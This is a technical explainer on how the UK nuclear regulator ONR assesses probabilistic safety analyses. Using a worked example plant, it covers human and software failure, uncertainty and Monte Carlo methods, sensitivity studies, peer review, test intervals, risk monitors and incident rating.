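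- Type B actions cause the fault. An electrician who disconnects the grid by mistake adds to the frequency of the initiating event. At full power, the records of past grid failures may already include such mistakes. For shutdown, ONR generally looks for a separate analysis of them.
- Type C actions follow the fault. An operator might fail to start a backup system by hand, or might misread the situation and do something harmful. Mistakes that change the course of the accident normally go into the event tree, while wrongly switching off a system goes into that system's fault tree.

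ONR expects the analyst to do a task analysis before estimating the probability of human error. The analyst breaks the job into steps, compares the time needed with the time available, and considers factors such as training, stress and alarm quality. Incident records alone are a poor guide to how often people make mistakes, because staff may not report them all.

Human errors can depend on one another. For example, a misleading alarm that defeats one operator may mislead a second as well. If two actions each fail with probability 0.01 and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴. If the first failure raises the chance of the second to 0.15, the joint probability is 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is 15 times higher. ONR wants analysts to use conditional probabilities for links within a sequence, then apply a lower limit to the combined probability, called a human performance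 limiting value. The limit allows for unforeseen errors and for influences such as a heavy overall workload. A human error probability below 10⁻⁵, for a single action or a whole sequence, should prompt further questions.

A dutyholder may argue that detailed analysis is unnecessary because the plant would meet the basic safety objective even if every operator action failed. ONR considers this argument valid only if the dutyholder has identified all the errors and their dependencies. Even then, the argument does not show which improvements would be reasonable, so inspectors should still ask for evidence that people can perform the important tasks.

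### Software

Software fails when conditions expose a flaw in its specification, design or code, rather than by wearing out. Every copy that meets those conditions can fail at once, so adding more copies gives little protection, and ONR looks to diversity instead.

Analysts have traditionally either left software failures out of PSAs or used high-confidence values taken from the grades in an engineering standard. The software very probably fails less often than a high-confidence value implies, so the value is pessimistic compared with the best estimates used elsewhere in the model. For computer-based safety systems, ONR does not accept high-confidence claims below 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, but a best estimate in a PSA may be lower if the dutyholder can support it.

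Suppose all three generators at the example plant had the same control software, and that a failure of this software would stop them all.

| Software failure probability | Core damage frequency per year | Share due to software |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.36 × 10⁻⁶ | 0% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.36 × 10⁻⁶ | 42% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 88% |

The difference between the last two rows is realistic. ONR says dutyholders have successfully argued for values about ten times lower than the high-confidence ones, often by citing the same software's record at other facilities.

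Tests can supply part of the evidence. Software with failure probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Confidence C that the true failure probability is at most p therefore requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C. For p = 10⁻⁴, 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, and 50% confidence takes about 7,000. The lower confidence may suit a PSA, but ONR does not accept statistical tests as the only support for a best estimate.

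There is no established method for estimating the probability of software failure. ONR's review of other industries found that some aviation analysts leave software failures out of their final figures, while NASA combines experience of similar software with test data on the specific software. ONR does not allow nuclear dutyholders to ignore software. It directs inspectors to focus on the claims that could change the conclusions, and accepts simpler treatment elsewhere. The model should also include spurious signals, since a faulty controller could start an accident and disable the protection against it.

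### Passive systems

Passive systems use natural forces and need no active power source. Those that work by gravity or stored pressure, such as control rods that drop into the core, are generally easy to test, and failure data are available from similar plants. Systems that rely on natural convection, in which hot fluid rises and cooler fluid takes its place, are harder to assess. The driving forces are small, so a blockage, a leak or a pocket of gas can stop the flow. Staff may also be unable to test the system fully before the plant operates.

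Analysts used to assume that convection systems were highly reliable and leave them out of the model. In ONR's view this was typically only slightly optimistic, because many active systems would have to fail first. But some recent designs rely on convection as a main way to cool the reactor or its containment after a fault, so leaving it out of their PSA could omit one of the main contributors to the risk. Inspectors concentrate on systems that carry a large share of the safety claim, and check that tests or calculations cover the full range of accident conditions in which those systems would have to work.

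### A design that is still changing

During design assessment there is no finished plant for the model to match. ONR therefore asks for a freeze date, the point at which the analysts fixed the design and operating information behind a submission. The models, data and supporting documents should all reflect the information fixed on that date. The design may change before ONR assesses the PSA, but the inspector can identify the later changes and ask how they would affect the results. Without a freeze date, a model might mix different versions of the design, such as a new cooling system with an old power supply.

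Operating procedures, test schedules and staffing plans may not exist yet, so analysts have to make assumptions about them. ONR expects a table that justifies each assumption and shows which part of the model it affects. The dutyholder also needs a process for reviewing the assumptions as information arrives. ONR does not accept an assumption in place of a fact that the analyst could have obtained.

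Suppose the failure probability of 0.01 for the example plant's backup set assumes monthly tests, as in the earlier calculation, but the future operator tests the set quarterly. The failure probability rises to 0.03, and the core damage frequency rises from 1.36 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ a year. If nobody has recorded the assumption, the people who write the maintenance schedule might not realise that they have tripled the estimated risk.

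For a plant in design or construction, ONR suggests that inspectors hold a detailed workshop on the assumptions and the analysis behind them. Once the plant is built, they can visit it to check a sample of the assumptions, and the dutyholder must update the model to reflect modifications and operating experience. For human actions, ONR wants the analysis to reflect how staff actually carry out their tasks, which may differ from the drawings and written procedures.

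## How inspectors treat uncertainty and sensitivity

The core damage frequency of the example plant has so far ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to about 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, depending on the analyst's assumptions. No dutyholder knows all the inputs to its PSA exactly, so an inspector wants to know how wrong the result could be, and whether the dutyholder's conclusions would still hold if it were that wrong.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

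A PSA is already a description of chance. A grid failure rate of 0.1 a year gives the average number of failures, but nobody can tell from it when the next one will come. Engineers call this randomness aleatory uncertainty, and better data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, for example about whether the true rate is 0.05 or 0.2 a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, divides the epistemic part into three in NUREG-1855, its guide to uncertainty in risk assessments:

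- Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as failure rates and human error probabilities. Most of these events are rare, so the data are thin. They can also be ambiguous, because a maintenance record may not show whether a defect would have stopped the equipment from doing its job.
- Model uncertainty concerns how to represent the plant. Experts may disagree about how the seals of a reactor coolant pump behave without cooling, or whether equipment keeps working in a room that has lost its ventilation.
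- Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. The analyst may know about the omission, as with a missing shutdown analysis, or may never have thought of it. Analysts also typically leave out the effects of ageing and of how the operator runs its organisation.

The boundaries between types of uncertainty are not sharp. For instance, the beta factor of 0.05 for the example plant's diesels is a parameter, but using a beta-factor model at all is a modelling choice.

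The *PSA Explanatory Note* (2007) from WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, recommends Monte Carlo simulation for uncertainty in the most important input data and sensitivity studies for modelling choices. It accepts that analysts usually cannot quantify the effect of incompleteness. ONR bases its advice in TAG 116 on that note and warns inspectors that a Monte Carlo result covers only one contribution to the total uncertainty. A narrow range may only mean that the failure data are good, because the range leaves out doubts about how the analyst grouped the initiating events, modelled the operators or estimated the reliability of equipment outside the conditions it was qualified for.

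### Error factors and Monte Carlo runs

Analysts commonly describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows the normal bell curve. This suits a quantity that cannot be negative and that people know only to within a factor of three or ten. Two numbers define the distribution: the median and the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. With an error factor of 3, the analyst is 95% sure that the true rate is less than three times the median, and 95% sure that it is more than a third of it. The spread σ and the mean follow from these:

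σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)

The mean is always higher than the median, because the distribution has a long tail of high values.

The largest cut set of the example plant has three members: loss of the grid, a shared failure of both main diesels, and failure of the backup generator. If the analyst's figures for them are medians, and the error factors are 3, 3 and 10, the results are as follows:

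| | Median | Error factor | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the grid, per year | 0.1 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.3 |
| Shared failure of both main diesels | 0.001 | 3 | 0.00125 | 0.003 |
| Failure of the backup generator | 0.01 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.1 |
| Whole cut set, per year | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

When independent lognormal quantities multiply, their σ² values add. Here they are 0.446, 0.446 and 1.960, which total 2.852, so σ is 1.689. The mean is then exp(1.426), or about 4.2, times the median, and the 95th percentile is exp(1.645 × 1.689), or about 16, times the median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles would give 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is far too pessimistic because all three inputs are unlikely to be that high at once. The true frequency has only about a 0.4% chance of being at least 9 × 10⁻⁵.

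Reporting the median of 10⁻⁶ as the mean would understate the expected number of accidents by a factor of four. Among a thousand plants with this spread of true frequencies, the few with very high frequencies would have most of the accidents. The mean of a total is also the sum of the means of its cut sets, as a PSA requires, but medians cannot be added in this way. Using medians would also undervalue safety improvements in a dutyholder's cost-benefit analysis. ONR looks for a mean value and a statistical description of its uncertainty for every initiating event and basic event in the model.

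The mean is not a cautious figure either. In this example it is at about the 80th percentile, so there is a one in five chance that the true frequency is higher.

Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation because no simple formula gives the spread of the total accident frequency when thousands of cut sets share many events. The software draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the accident frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results estimates the mean, and sorting them gives the percentiles.

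The calculation also shows which data would be most worth improving. The backup generator accounts for 69% of the cut set's total σ². If more tests reduced the generator's error factor from 10 to 3 and left the median unchanged, the mean frequency would fall from 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year without any change to the plant. However, the tests might show that the median had been too low.

### Components that share a data source

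The example plant's two main diesels are the same model, and the analyst estimated the failure probability of both from one set of records. If those records understate how often such diesels fail, they do so for both machines. A Monte Carlo run should therefore draw one value in each trial and use it for both diesels. If it draws separate values, a high one will often be paired with a low one, and the mean result will be too low.

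For a lognormal failure probability q, the size of the error is:

mean of q² = (mean of q)² × exp(σ²)

With an error factor of 3, exp(σ²) is 1.56. If each diesel has a mean failure probability of 0.02, the mean probability that both fail independently is 0.00062, rather than the 0.0004 given by multiplying 0.02 by itself. For a pair of valves that rarely fail, with an error factor of 10 on their failure rate, the true mean would be about seven times the product of the two means.

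Specialists call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. It differs from common cause failure, though the two are easily confused. It arises because the analyst's uncertainty is common to all the diesels, even though they do not affect each other here and need not share any physical weakness. At the example plant the effect is modest because common cause failure already dominates. With β held at 0.05, the core damage frequency rises by 15%, from 1.36 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.56 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

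This correlation explains why ONR tells inspectors in TAG 030 to check that the dutyholder compared the numerical criteria with the mean from the uncertainty calculation, not with the figure obtained by putting the mean of each input into the cut sets. The two are the same when all the inputs are independent, but the simple figure is lower when events share data. The NRC likewise treats the effect on the mean as the main issue with parameter uncertainty, because many of its acceptance guidelines apply to means. Most current PSA software can handle the correlation if the analyst specifies which events share data. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, has published companion guidance on the subject.

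In a Level 2 PSA, some probabilities express ignorance about a fixed fact. An analyst may give the containment a 0.1 probability of failing at a certain pressure when in fact it would either always fail or never fail at that pressure, and nobody knows which. ONR expects the software to set this probability to 1 in a tenth of the trials and to 0 in the rest, unless the analyst justifies another method. Suppose that core damage at the example plant always produced this pressure. The mean release frequency would be 1.36 × 10⁻⁷ a year whether the software sampled the probability in this way or used a fixed value of 0.1. But sampling would also show a 10% chance that the frequency is ten times higher than the mean, which a fixed value would not show.

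### Sensitivity studies

A probability distribution is a poor way to express doubt about a modelling choice, such as whether one diesel generator is enough to cool the fuel. In a sensitivity study, the analyst changes an assumption, a failure rate or a success criterion, runs the model again and checks whether the conclusion still holds. Under principle AV.6 of the 2014 SAPs, dutyholders should study the effect of their assumptions, data and calculation methods.

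Suppose the owner of the example plant claims a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁵ a year, a target that many regulators outside the UK apply.

| Change to the model | Core damage frequency per year | Below 10⁻⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| The grid fails twice as often | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| β is 0.1 instead of 0.05 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| The backup generator fails with probability 0.03 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
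| All three of these changes together | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | No |
| Both main diesels must work to cool the fuel | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | No |

The claim holds if any one of the three changes is made to the data, but fails if all three are made together. This is why ONR looks for studies that vary assumptions together as well as one at a time. The claim also fails if the success criterion is wrong, so an inspector would have good reason to examine the cooling calculation before asking for better data on the grid.

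An analysis may be used to choose between options rather than to estimate the total risk. Suppose the owner can either add a third identical diesel or halve the failure probability of the backup generator. Improving the backup cuts the risk by 50% whatever the value of β. The third diesel cuts it by 14% if β is 0.1, 26% if it is 0.05, 48% if it is 0.02 and 65% if it is 0.01. Improving the backup therefore reduces the risk more unless β is below about 0.02. The owner can make this choice without knowing β precisely, even though the estimate of the total risk depends heavily on it.

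For software, where no established method gives a best estimate, ONR suggests that inspectors consider asking for several versions of the calculation. The base case uses best estimates. Another version uses the high-confidence values from engineering standards, which helps in setting reliability requirements. A third assumes that the software never fails, so that specialists can judge the hardware alone. Further runs use a range of other values. Control specialists are also likely to want a run in which every software failure disables all copies at once.

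A weakness of sensitivity studies is that the analyst chooses what to vary and by how much. For example, doubling the grid failure rate is a mild test if the true rate could be five times higher. ONR wants the studies to cover a sufficiently wide range of conditions, and suggests choosing which events to vary by using importance measures, which rank events by their effect on the risk. Under the 2014 principles, ONR expects further analysis by independent methods if the results depend on a modelling assumption. The corresponding principle in the 2026 draft, AV.4, replaces the sentence about further analysis with a more general statement that dutyholders should use sensitivity analysis to manage uncertainty.

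### What the dutyholder should record

ONR expects the owner of a PSA to record the uncertainties in each task of the analysis systematically. The purpose is practical. Someone who later wants to use the model to plan maintenance, for instance, needs to know which parts of it are weak and whether they matter for that use. For a Level 1 PSA, ONR looks in particular for:

- an explicit list of the sources of uncertainty
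- a justification for the error factors, which the analyst should have assigned systematically and which should be wider where the figures rest on expert judgement
- the sensitivity studies and their results
- an explanation of which uncertainties contribute most to the uncertainty in the results
- a demonstration that the overall conclusions still hold
- a description of the steps taken to reduce the most important uncertainties

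The error factors deserve attention because they are often judgements. An overconfident analyst will choose small ones, and the Monte Carlo run will then produce a narrower range and a lower mean. With error factors of 3 for all three members, the cut set in the earlier example would have a mean only twice its median.

The 2014 principles call for steps to reduce any uncertainty that could undermine confidence in the results. Under the 2026 draft, ONR would ask dutyholders to minimise uncertainties only "when risk significant". The difference may be small in practice, because an uncertainty that barely affects the risk is unlikely to undermine confidence in the results.

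Some uncertainties remain whatever the dutyholder does. When a PSA supports a particular decision, ONR accepts three ways of dealing with them. The dutyholder can show that it has minimised the most important ones, show that they do not affect the result, or allow for them in the decision by applying the precautionary principle.

Uncertainty matters most when a risk estimate is close to a basic safety level (BSL). ONR advises inspectors to pay more attention to the PSA, its assumptions and its uncertainties when the risk is near or above a BSL. If an estimate has the same spread as the cut set above, the true risk has an 18% chance of exceeding the BSL when the mean is 10% below it, and a 1.4% chance when the mean is a tenth of it. These figures account only for parameter uncertainty.

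For the same reason, ONR tells inspectors not to be drawn into arguments about refining the data to bring a number just under a target. Such a revision does not make an unsafe plant safe. Inspectors should treat the targets as approximate guidelines and take a pessimistic view of the estimate when a plant only just meets one. Even when a risk is below the regulatory focus level, the draft lets inspectors leave it alone only if the estimate is credible.

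### Predicted frequencies and the accident record

The accident record provides a check that does not depend on the analyst's assumptions. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time three accidents have melted the cores of five large reactors: one at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ core melts per reactor-year, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per reactor-year (one in about 6,700 reactor-years). The accident rate is the better basis for a statistical test because the three melts at Fukushima had the same cause. Adding the partial melts in early and experimental reactors would raise both figures.

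If every reactor had had a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, the expected number of accidents worldwide in that time would have been 0.2. The chance of three or more would have been about 0.1%.

Researchers have made more careful estimates, though they have not all measured the same thing. In *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, Minh Ha-Duong and Venance Journé (2014) compiled a list of accidents from the literature because there was no authoritative public record. They put the historical frequency of a major accident somewhere in the world at 14% in a random five-year period, or about one every 33 years. They defined a major accident as level 7, the highest on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which excludes Three Mile Island.

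In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2016), Suvrat Raju used Bayesian methods to test the industry's predicted accident frequencies against the accident record. He concluded that the record rules out those predictions with very high confidence, even after allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between periods and regions.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette measured severity mainly by cost. They found that the rate of events costing more than $20 million fell after Chernobyl to about 0.003 per reactor-year. They used the distribution of costs to estimate a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years, and a 50% chance of one at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. With about 400 reactors operating, the Three Mile Island estimate corresponds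 to roughly 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, close to the rate given by a simple count.

Defenders of PSA reply that the record mixes very different reactors. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with an unstable core and no Western-style containment building, and it has little bearing on a modern pressurised water reactor. But excluding Chernobyl still leaves two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, or 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and excluding the Soviet design's operating years as well would raise that figure slightly.

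Another reply is that three accidents are too few for a precise estimate. The 90% confidence interval is wide, running from about 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, but even its lower end is four times the 10⁻⁵ target.

That comparison is less clearly fair, because 10⁻⁵ is a demanding target for plants mostly designed decades ago. In 1999 the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group on nuclear safety recommended 10⁻⁴ for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ for future ones, and the record is statistically consistent with 10⁻⁴. Many published core damage frequencies have also come from models of limited scope, while the record includes every cause. Part of the difference is therefore completeness uncertainty, not an error in the failure rates.

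Operators have also modified their plants and training after each accident, so the historical average may overstate the present risk. The fall in the rate of costly events after Chernobyl supports this, but the record since Fukushima is too short to confirm it. Reactors have since run for some 6,000 reactor-years without another core melt, but even at the old rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the chance of that would be about 40%. Showing with 95% confidence that the frequency is below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year would take 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or about 700 years of operation by the present world fleet.

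The record therefore cannot confirm or refute one modern plant's PSA, but it gives reason to doubt that a very low estimate is as certain as its Monte Carlo range implies. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that the example plant's PSA has missed something serious, and that the true core damage frequency would then be 10⁻⁴ a year, as in the historical record. The mean frequency would rise from 1.36 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.35 × 10⁻⁶ a year. More than two-fifths of that frequency would come from the possibility that the model is wrong, and better failure data for the diesels would not reduce that part.

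## Peer review, quality control and keeping the model up to date

Peer review can reduce the chance that a PSA has missed something serious, which better failure data cannot remove. Suppose reviewers of the example plant's model would find half of all such omissions, and the owner would then fix the weaknesses they revealed. The chance of a serious hidden flaw would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the mean core damage frequency would fall by about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Adding a third main diesel would reduce that frequency by only about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

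### What makes a model reviewable

A reactor PSA contains thousands of events, and a reviewer needs to be able to trace any of them to its source. In TAG 030, ONR asks for documents that link each part of the model to plant information or, where none exists, to a stated assumption. For the example plant's main diesels, a reviewer should be able to go from the event in the fault tree to its failure probability of 0.02, then to the numbers of failures and starts used to calculate it, and then to the maintenance records. The reviewer can then check whether the records cover the same parts as the event in the model, and whether the analyst counted the starts or estimated them.

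Reviewers also need to know which version of each item they have. The freeze date fixes the plant information, and the dutyholder's quality procedures must control the models, datasets and software in the same way. Otherwise an analyst might revise a cooling calculation while a colleague's event tree still relies on the old result. ONR looks for evidence that analysts used the computer codes within their limits and had suitable qualifications and experience. It also asks for all the computer files and a way to run them, normally a licence for the PSA software.

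In the 2026 draft, ONR adds that the owner of a safety case should oversee any use of artificial intelligence in producing it and should tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis.

### Who checks the model, and what they can miss

The dutyholder's own staff check the work first, under the quality arrangements that licence condition 17 requires. They know the plant well and can catch slips such as a mistyped failure rate or a valve missing from a fault tree, but they often share the analyst's assumptions. If everyone on the project believes that one diesel is enough to cool the fuel, nobody may think to question it. Inspectors can audit the procedures for each task and ask the dutyholder to assess its own PSA against TAG 030.

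Independent peer reviewers are more likely to question such beliefs because they did not build the model, but they know less about the plant. Independence is also a matter of degree. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022), a US guide for newer types of reactor, bars reviewers from judging any part of an analysis that they worked on or supervised. But the NRC accepts that absolute independence can be hard to combine with enough expertise, since few outsiders understand a novel reactor in detail. It therefore agrees that people who know the design should support the review. Their help gives the reviewers more information but also makes them rely more on the project's own view of its design.

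ONR expects the dutyholder to have every aspect of the PSA independently reviewed in enough depth to give confidence in it. Inspectors may ask for the reviewers' findings and the dutyholder's plan for dealing with them, and use both to choose the sample of the PSA that they examine themselves.

A small random sample is a weak check. If a model has 2,000 events and ten contain serious errors, an inspector who examines 50 events at random has a 78% chance of missing all ten errors. If all the errors were among the 200 events that contribute most to the risk, and the inspector drew the 50 at random from that group, the chance would fall to about 5%. This is a good reason to choose the sample by importance, but the ranking comes from the model under review, and an error can make an important event look trivial. If an analyst overlooked the shared fuel tank in an earlier example, the model would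 have no event for it and the ranking would omit it.

The three checks are less independent than they look, much like the example plant's diesels. If each check independently missed 20% of serious errors, only 0.8% would get past all three. But if 5% of serious errors were of a kind that most PSA specialists would overlook, at least 5% would probably get through. Specialists in other fields can help catch such errors, and TAG 030 encourages PSA inspectors to work with colleagues in areas such as human factors, control systems and structural integrity.

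### American standards and international reviews

The most widely used benchmarks for reviewing a PSA are standards that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish jointly. Each standard sets high-level requirements for every part of the analysis and breaks them down into detailed supporting requirements, which specify what the analyst must achieve but leave the choice of method open.

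The standards use capability categories where the supporting requirements differ in how demanding they are. Capability Category I calls for enough detail to identify the most significant accident sequences at the level of whole functions or systems. Category II calls for a realistic assessment in line with current good practice. The NRC expects Category II to be sufficient for most uses, and accepts Category I for some requirements in some applications. A third, higher category existed until the 2022 edition of the main standard (American Nuclear Society, *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard for level 1/large early release*, 2024).

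Peer reviewers assign a category to each supporting requirement and write up the problems they find. A "finding" is something the owner must address for the PSA to be technically adequate, while a "suggestion" is a desirable improvement. Reviewers can also record good practice, or flag a method that is new or beyond their expertise. A PSA with an isolated mistake does not necessarily fail a requirement, but the owner still has to correct the mistake or show that it does not matter to the decision.

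The NRC uses peer review results to reduce its own work. Under the approach in NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, the owner follows an NRC-endorsed standard and commissions a peer review by an endorsed process. NRC staff then have less need to do their own in-depth review and can concentrate on the key assumptions and the problems that the peer reviewers identified. This makes the regulator more reliant on the peer reviewers.

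ONR has not endorsed the standards in this way. It has recognised some of them as relevant good practice for reactors, but it has not reviewed them comprehensively, and dutyholders have not used all of them in the PSAs that ONR has assessed. ONR considers them likely to be a good source because vendors, designers and operators use them worldwide.

A PSA can meet the main US standard and still fall short of what ONR wants. The American Nuclear Society says the standard covers accidents that begin at power and sets requirements for calculating core damage frequency and large early release frequency. A British dutyholder also has to consider shutdown, the fuel route and smaller releases, and present results that can be compared with ONR's risk levels.

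The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers another outside check. At a country's request, it sends a team of experts from several countries to compare a PSA with the agency's safety standards. The team can bring experience of different reactors and regulators, but its visit is short and its recommendations are not binding. The IAEA has also published guides for regulators who review Level 1 and Level 2 PSAs. ONR lists these as potentially useful, but warns inspectors to check that they still apply, because the IAEA does not routinely update this class of document.

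### Keeping the PSA living

A review covers one version of the model, but the plant keeps changing. A living PSA is one that its owner updates as necessary to reflect the plant's current design and operation, with documentation that links each part of the model to plant information or a stated assumption. The definition includes documentation because, when a pump is replaced, whoever updates the model must be able to find every event that depends on it.

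In ONR's 2026 draft, physical, operational and organisational changes can all trigger an update, as can operating experience and new understanding of the facility. New data can change the results substantially even if the plant itself has not changed. In an earlier example, the plant's own records raised the estimated failure probability of each main diesel from 0.02 to 0.033. With a beta factor of 0.05, that change would almost double the core damage frequency, from 1.36 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.67 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

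Under TAG 030, ONR looks for an update at least every three years. The text of the draft principles calls for updates "as needed" and gives no interval. In the United States, holders of a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, must upgrade their analysis every four years. The NRC also asks for a new peer review after an upgrade, such as the adoption of a new method, though the review may cover only the part that changed. Between updates, owners should consider the cumulative effect of changes not yet included in the model.

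Periodic safety reviews, normally held every ten years, allow the dutyholder to compare the whole PSA with current good practice and to look for slow changes, such as ageing equipment, that no single modification would reveal. ONR also expects interim reviews, whose timing depends on the number of plant modifications and their safety significance.

### How test intervals enter the model

Maintenance staff can change the estimated risk without touching the design, by testing equipment more or less often. Standby equipment can develop a fault that nobody notices until the next test. If such faults arise at a rate λ, the probability that the equipment is faulty at a time t after a successful test is about λt. This probability rises in a straight line until the next test, when staff find and repair any fault, and then drops back to zero. Plotted over several tests, it looks like the teeth of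 a saw. For a test interval T, the peak is λT and the average is half of that:

average unavailability ≈ λT ÷ 2

The example plant's backup generator develops 0.24 hidden faults a year and is tested monthly, so the chance that it has a hidden fault averages 1% but rises to 2% just before each test.

More frequent testing is not always better, because equipment may be unavailable during a test. For example, each test might take the generator out of service for four hours.

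| Test interval | Unavailable through hidden faults | Unavailable during tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| One month | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Three months | 3.0% | 0.2% | 3.2% |

For a test of length τ, the total is lowest when the interval between tests is √(2τ ÷ λ), which here is about 23 days. This calculation leaves out the wear caused by repeated starts and the chance that staff will leave a valve in the wrong position after a test. Inspectors are to consider both when a dutyholder uses its PSA to justify a new test schedule.

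The sawtooth model can also exaggerate the effect of testing. The demand itself causes some failures, however recently staff tested the equipment. ONR notes that a less common version of the model adds a fixed probability for these failures. If they made up half of the backup generator's 1%, moving from monthly to quarterly tests would raise the average to 2%, not 3%.

The timing of tests matters when two machines back each other up. Suppose each main diesel has an average failure probability of 0.02, all of it from hidden faults. Multiplying the averages gives a probability of 0.0004 that both have independent faults. But if staff test both diesels on the same day, both are most likely to be faulty just before the next test, and the true average is 0.00053. Testing them half an interval apart reduces this average to 0.00033 and makes the same crew less likely to repeat a mistake on both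 machines.

ONR warns inspectors about "salami-slicing", in which a dutyholder justifies a series of changes one at a time. Suppose the example plant's owner wants to double the test interval for the main diesels, which would double their failure probability, and to triple the interval for the backup generator.

| Change to the tests | Core damage frequency per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | |
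| Main diesels only | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Backup generator only | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The combined increase is almost twice the sum of the separate ones, because the accident requires all three generators to fail. The calculation includes common cause failures, which also go undetected for longer when tests are less frequent.

### Risk monitors

An ordinary PSA gives the average risk over a year, accounting for the time that equipment spends out of service. Operators also need to know the current risk, for example while a particular pump is dismantled. A risk monitor recalculates the PSA for the plant's present configuration. Staff enter the operating mode and any unavailable equipment, and can raise the frequency of certain initiating events, for example when a storm threatens the grid. The software also drops factors such as the fraction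 of the year that a reactor spends at power, for example 90%, because the current operating mode is known.

For the example plant at power, with the other failure probabilities unchanged, a monitor would show:

| Equipment out of service | Core damage frequency per year | Multiple of the normal level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| One main diesel | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 |
| Backup generator | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
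| One main diesel and the backup generator | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1,500 |

These are annual rates, so the risk from an outage also depends on its length. If staff took one main diesel out of service for three days and then the backup generator for three days, the probability of core damage over the six days would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. If they took both out in the same three days, it would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 13 times higher. Planners can use the monitor to see such peaks in advance and move the work.

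At Heysham 2, Torness and Sizewell B, control room staff use a risk monitor to manage the plant's current configuration, and planners use it to schedule maintenance over the short, medium and long term. Managers also report the current risk level in daily briefings. Heysham 2 and Torness, the two advanced gas-cooled stations, use a monitor called ESOP, which covers operation at power and a limited range of start-up and shutdown states. Sizewell B uses RiskWatcher.

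A monitor's results are only as good as the PSA it uses. Some equipment has no event in the model, so staff have to mark a representative component as unavailable instead. ONR tells inspectors to check that the model covers the reactor's operating mode and connections between systems, and that station procedures explain when staff may use the monitor and what they must do about the result. Inspectors should also check how the dutyholder chose its risk thresholds, which can greatly affect how long equipment may be out of service. If the example plant's owner allowed each outage to add no more than 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage, the backup generator could be out for less than three days and a main diesel for almost 20 days. Doubling the threshold would double both periods.

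### Rerunning the models after an incident

ONR uses its copies of the dutyholders' models to judge how serious an incident was. When a dutyholder reports a nuclear safety incident, the PSA team first checks whether the model covers the event and the equipment involved. It considers incidents that removed or weakened protection, and reactor shutdowns in which safety systems were also lost. The analysts then change the model to match what happened, run it, and place the result in one of four classes:

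| Safety significance | Core damage probability, or increase in it | Same for an off-site release above 1 sievert |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |
| Moderate | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Low | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ |

For an initiating event that has occurred, the relevant figure is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core. If the example plant loses the grid with all its generators available, that probability is 1.36 × 10⁻³ × 0.01, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the event moderate. The earlier estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ left out common cause failure and would have made the event minor, so an omission in the PSA can lead the regulator to underrate an incident.

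The increase in core damage probability is a suitable measure for a fault that went undetected while nothing else went wrong. If staff discovered that the backup generator could not have started at any time in the past 30 days, the increase would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is also moderate.

In the anonymised grid-failure case, which rated high, ONR raised the frequency of grid loss instead of analysing each failure separately. This treats the failures as a sign of a less reliable grid supply to the facility rather than bad luck, which is reasonable when several happen close together. If the example plant's grid really failed once in ten years on average, the chance of three or more failures in one year would be about 1 in 6,500.

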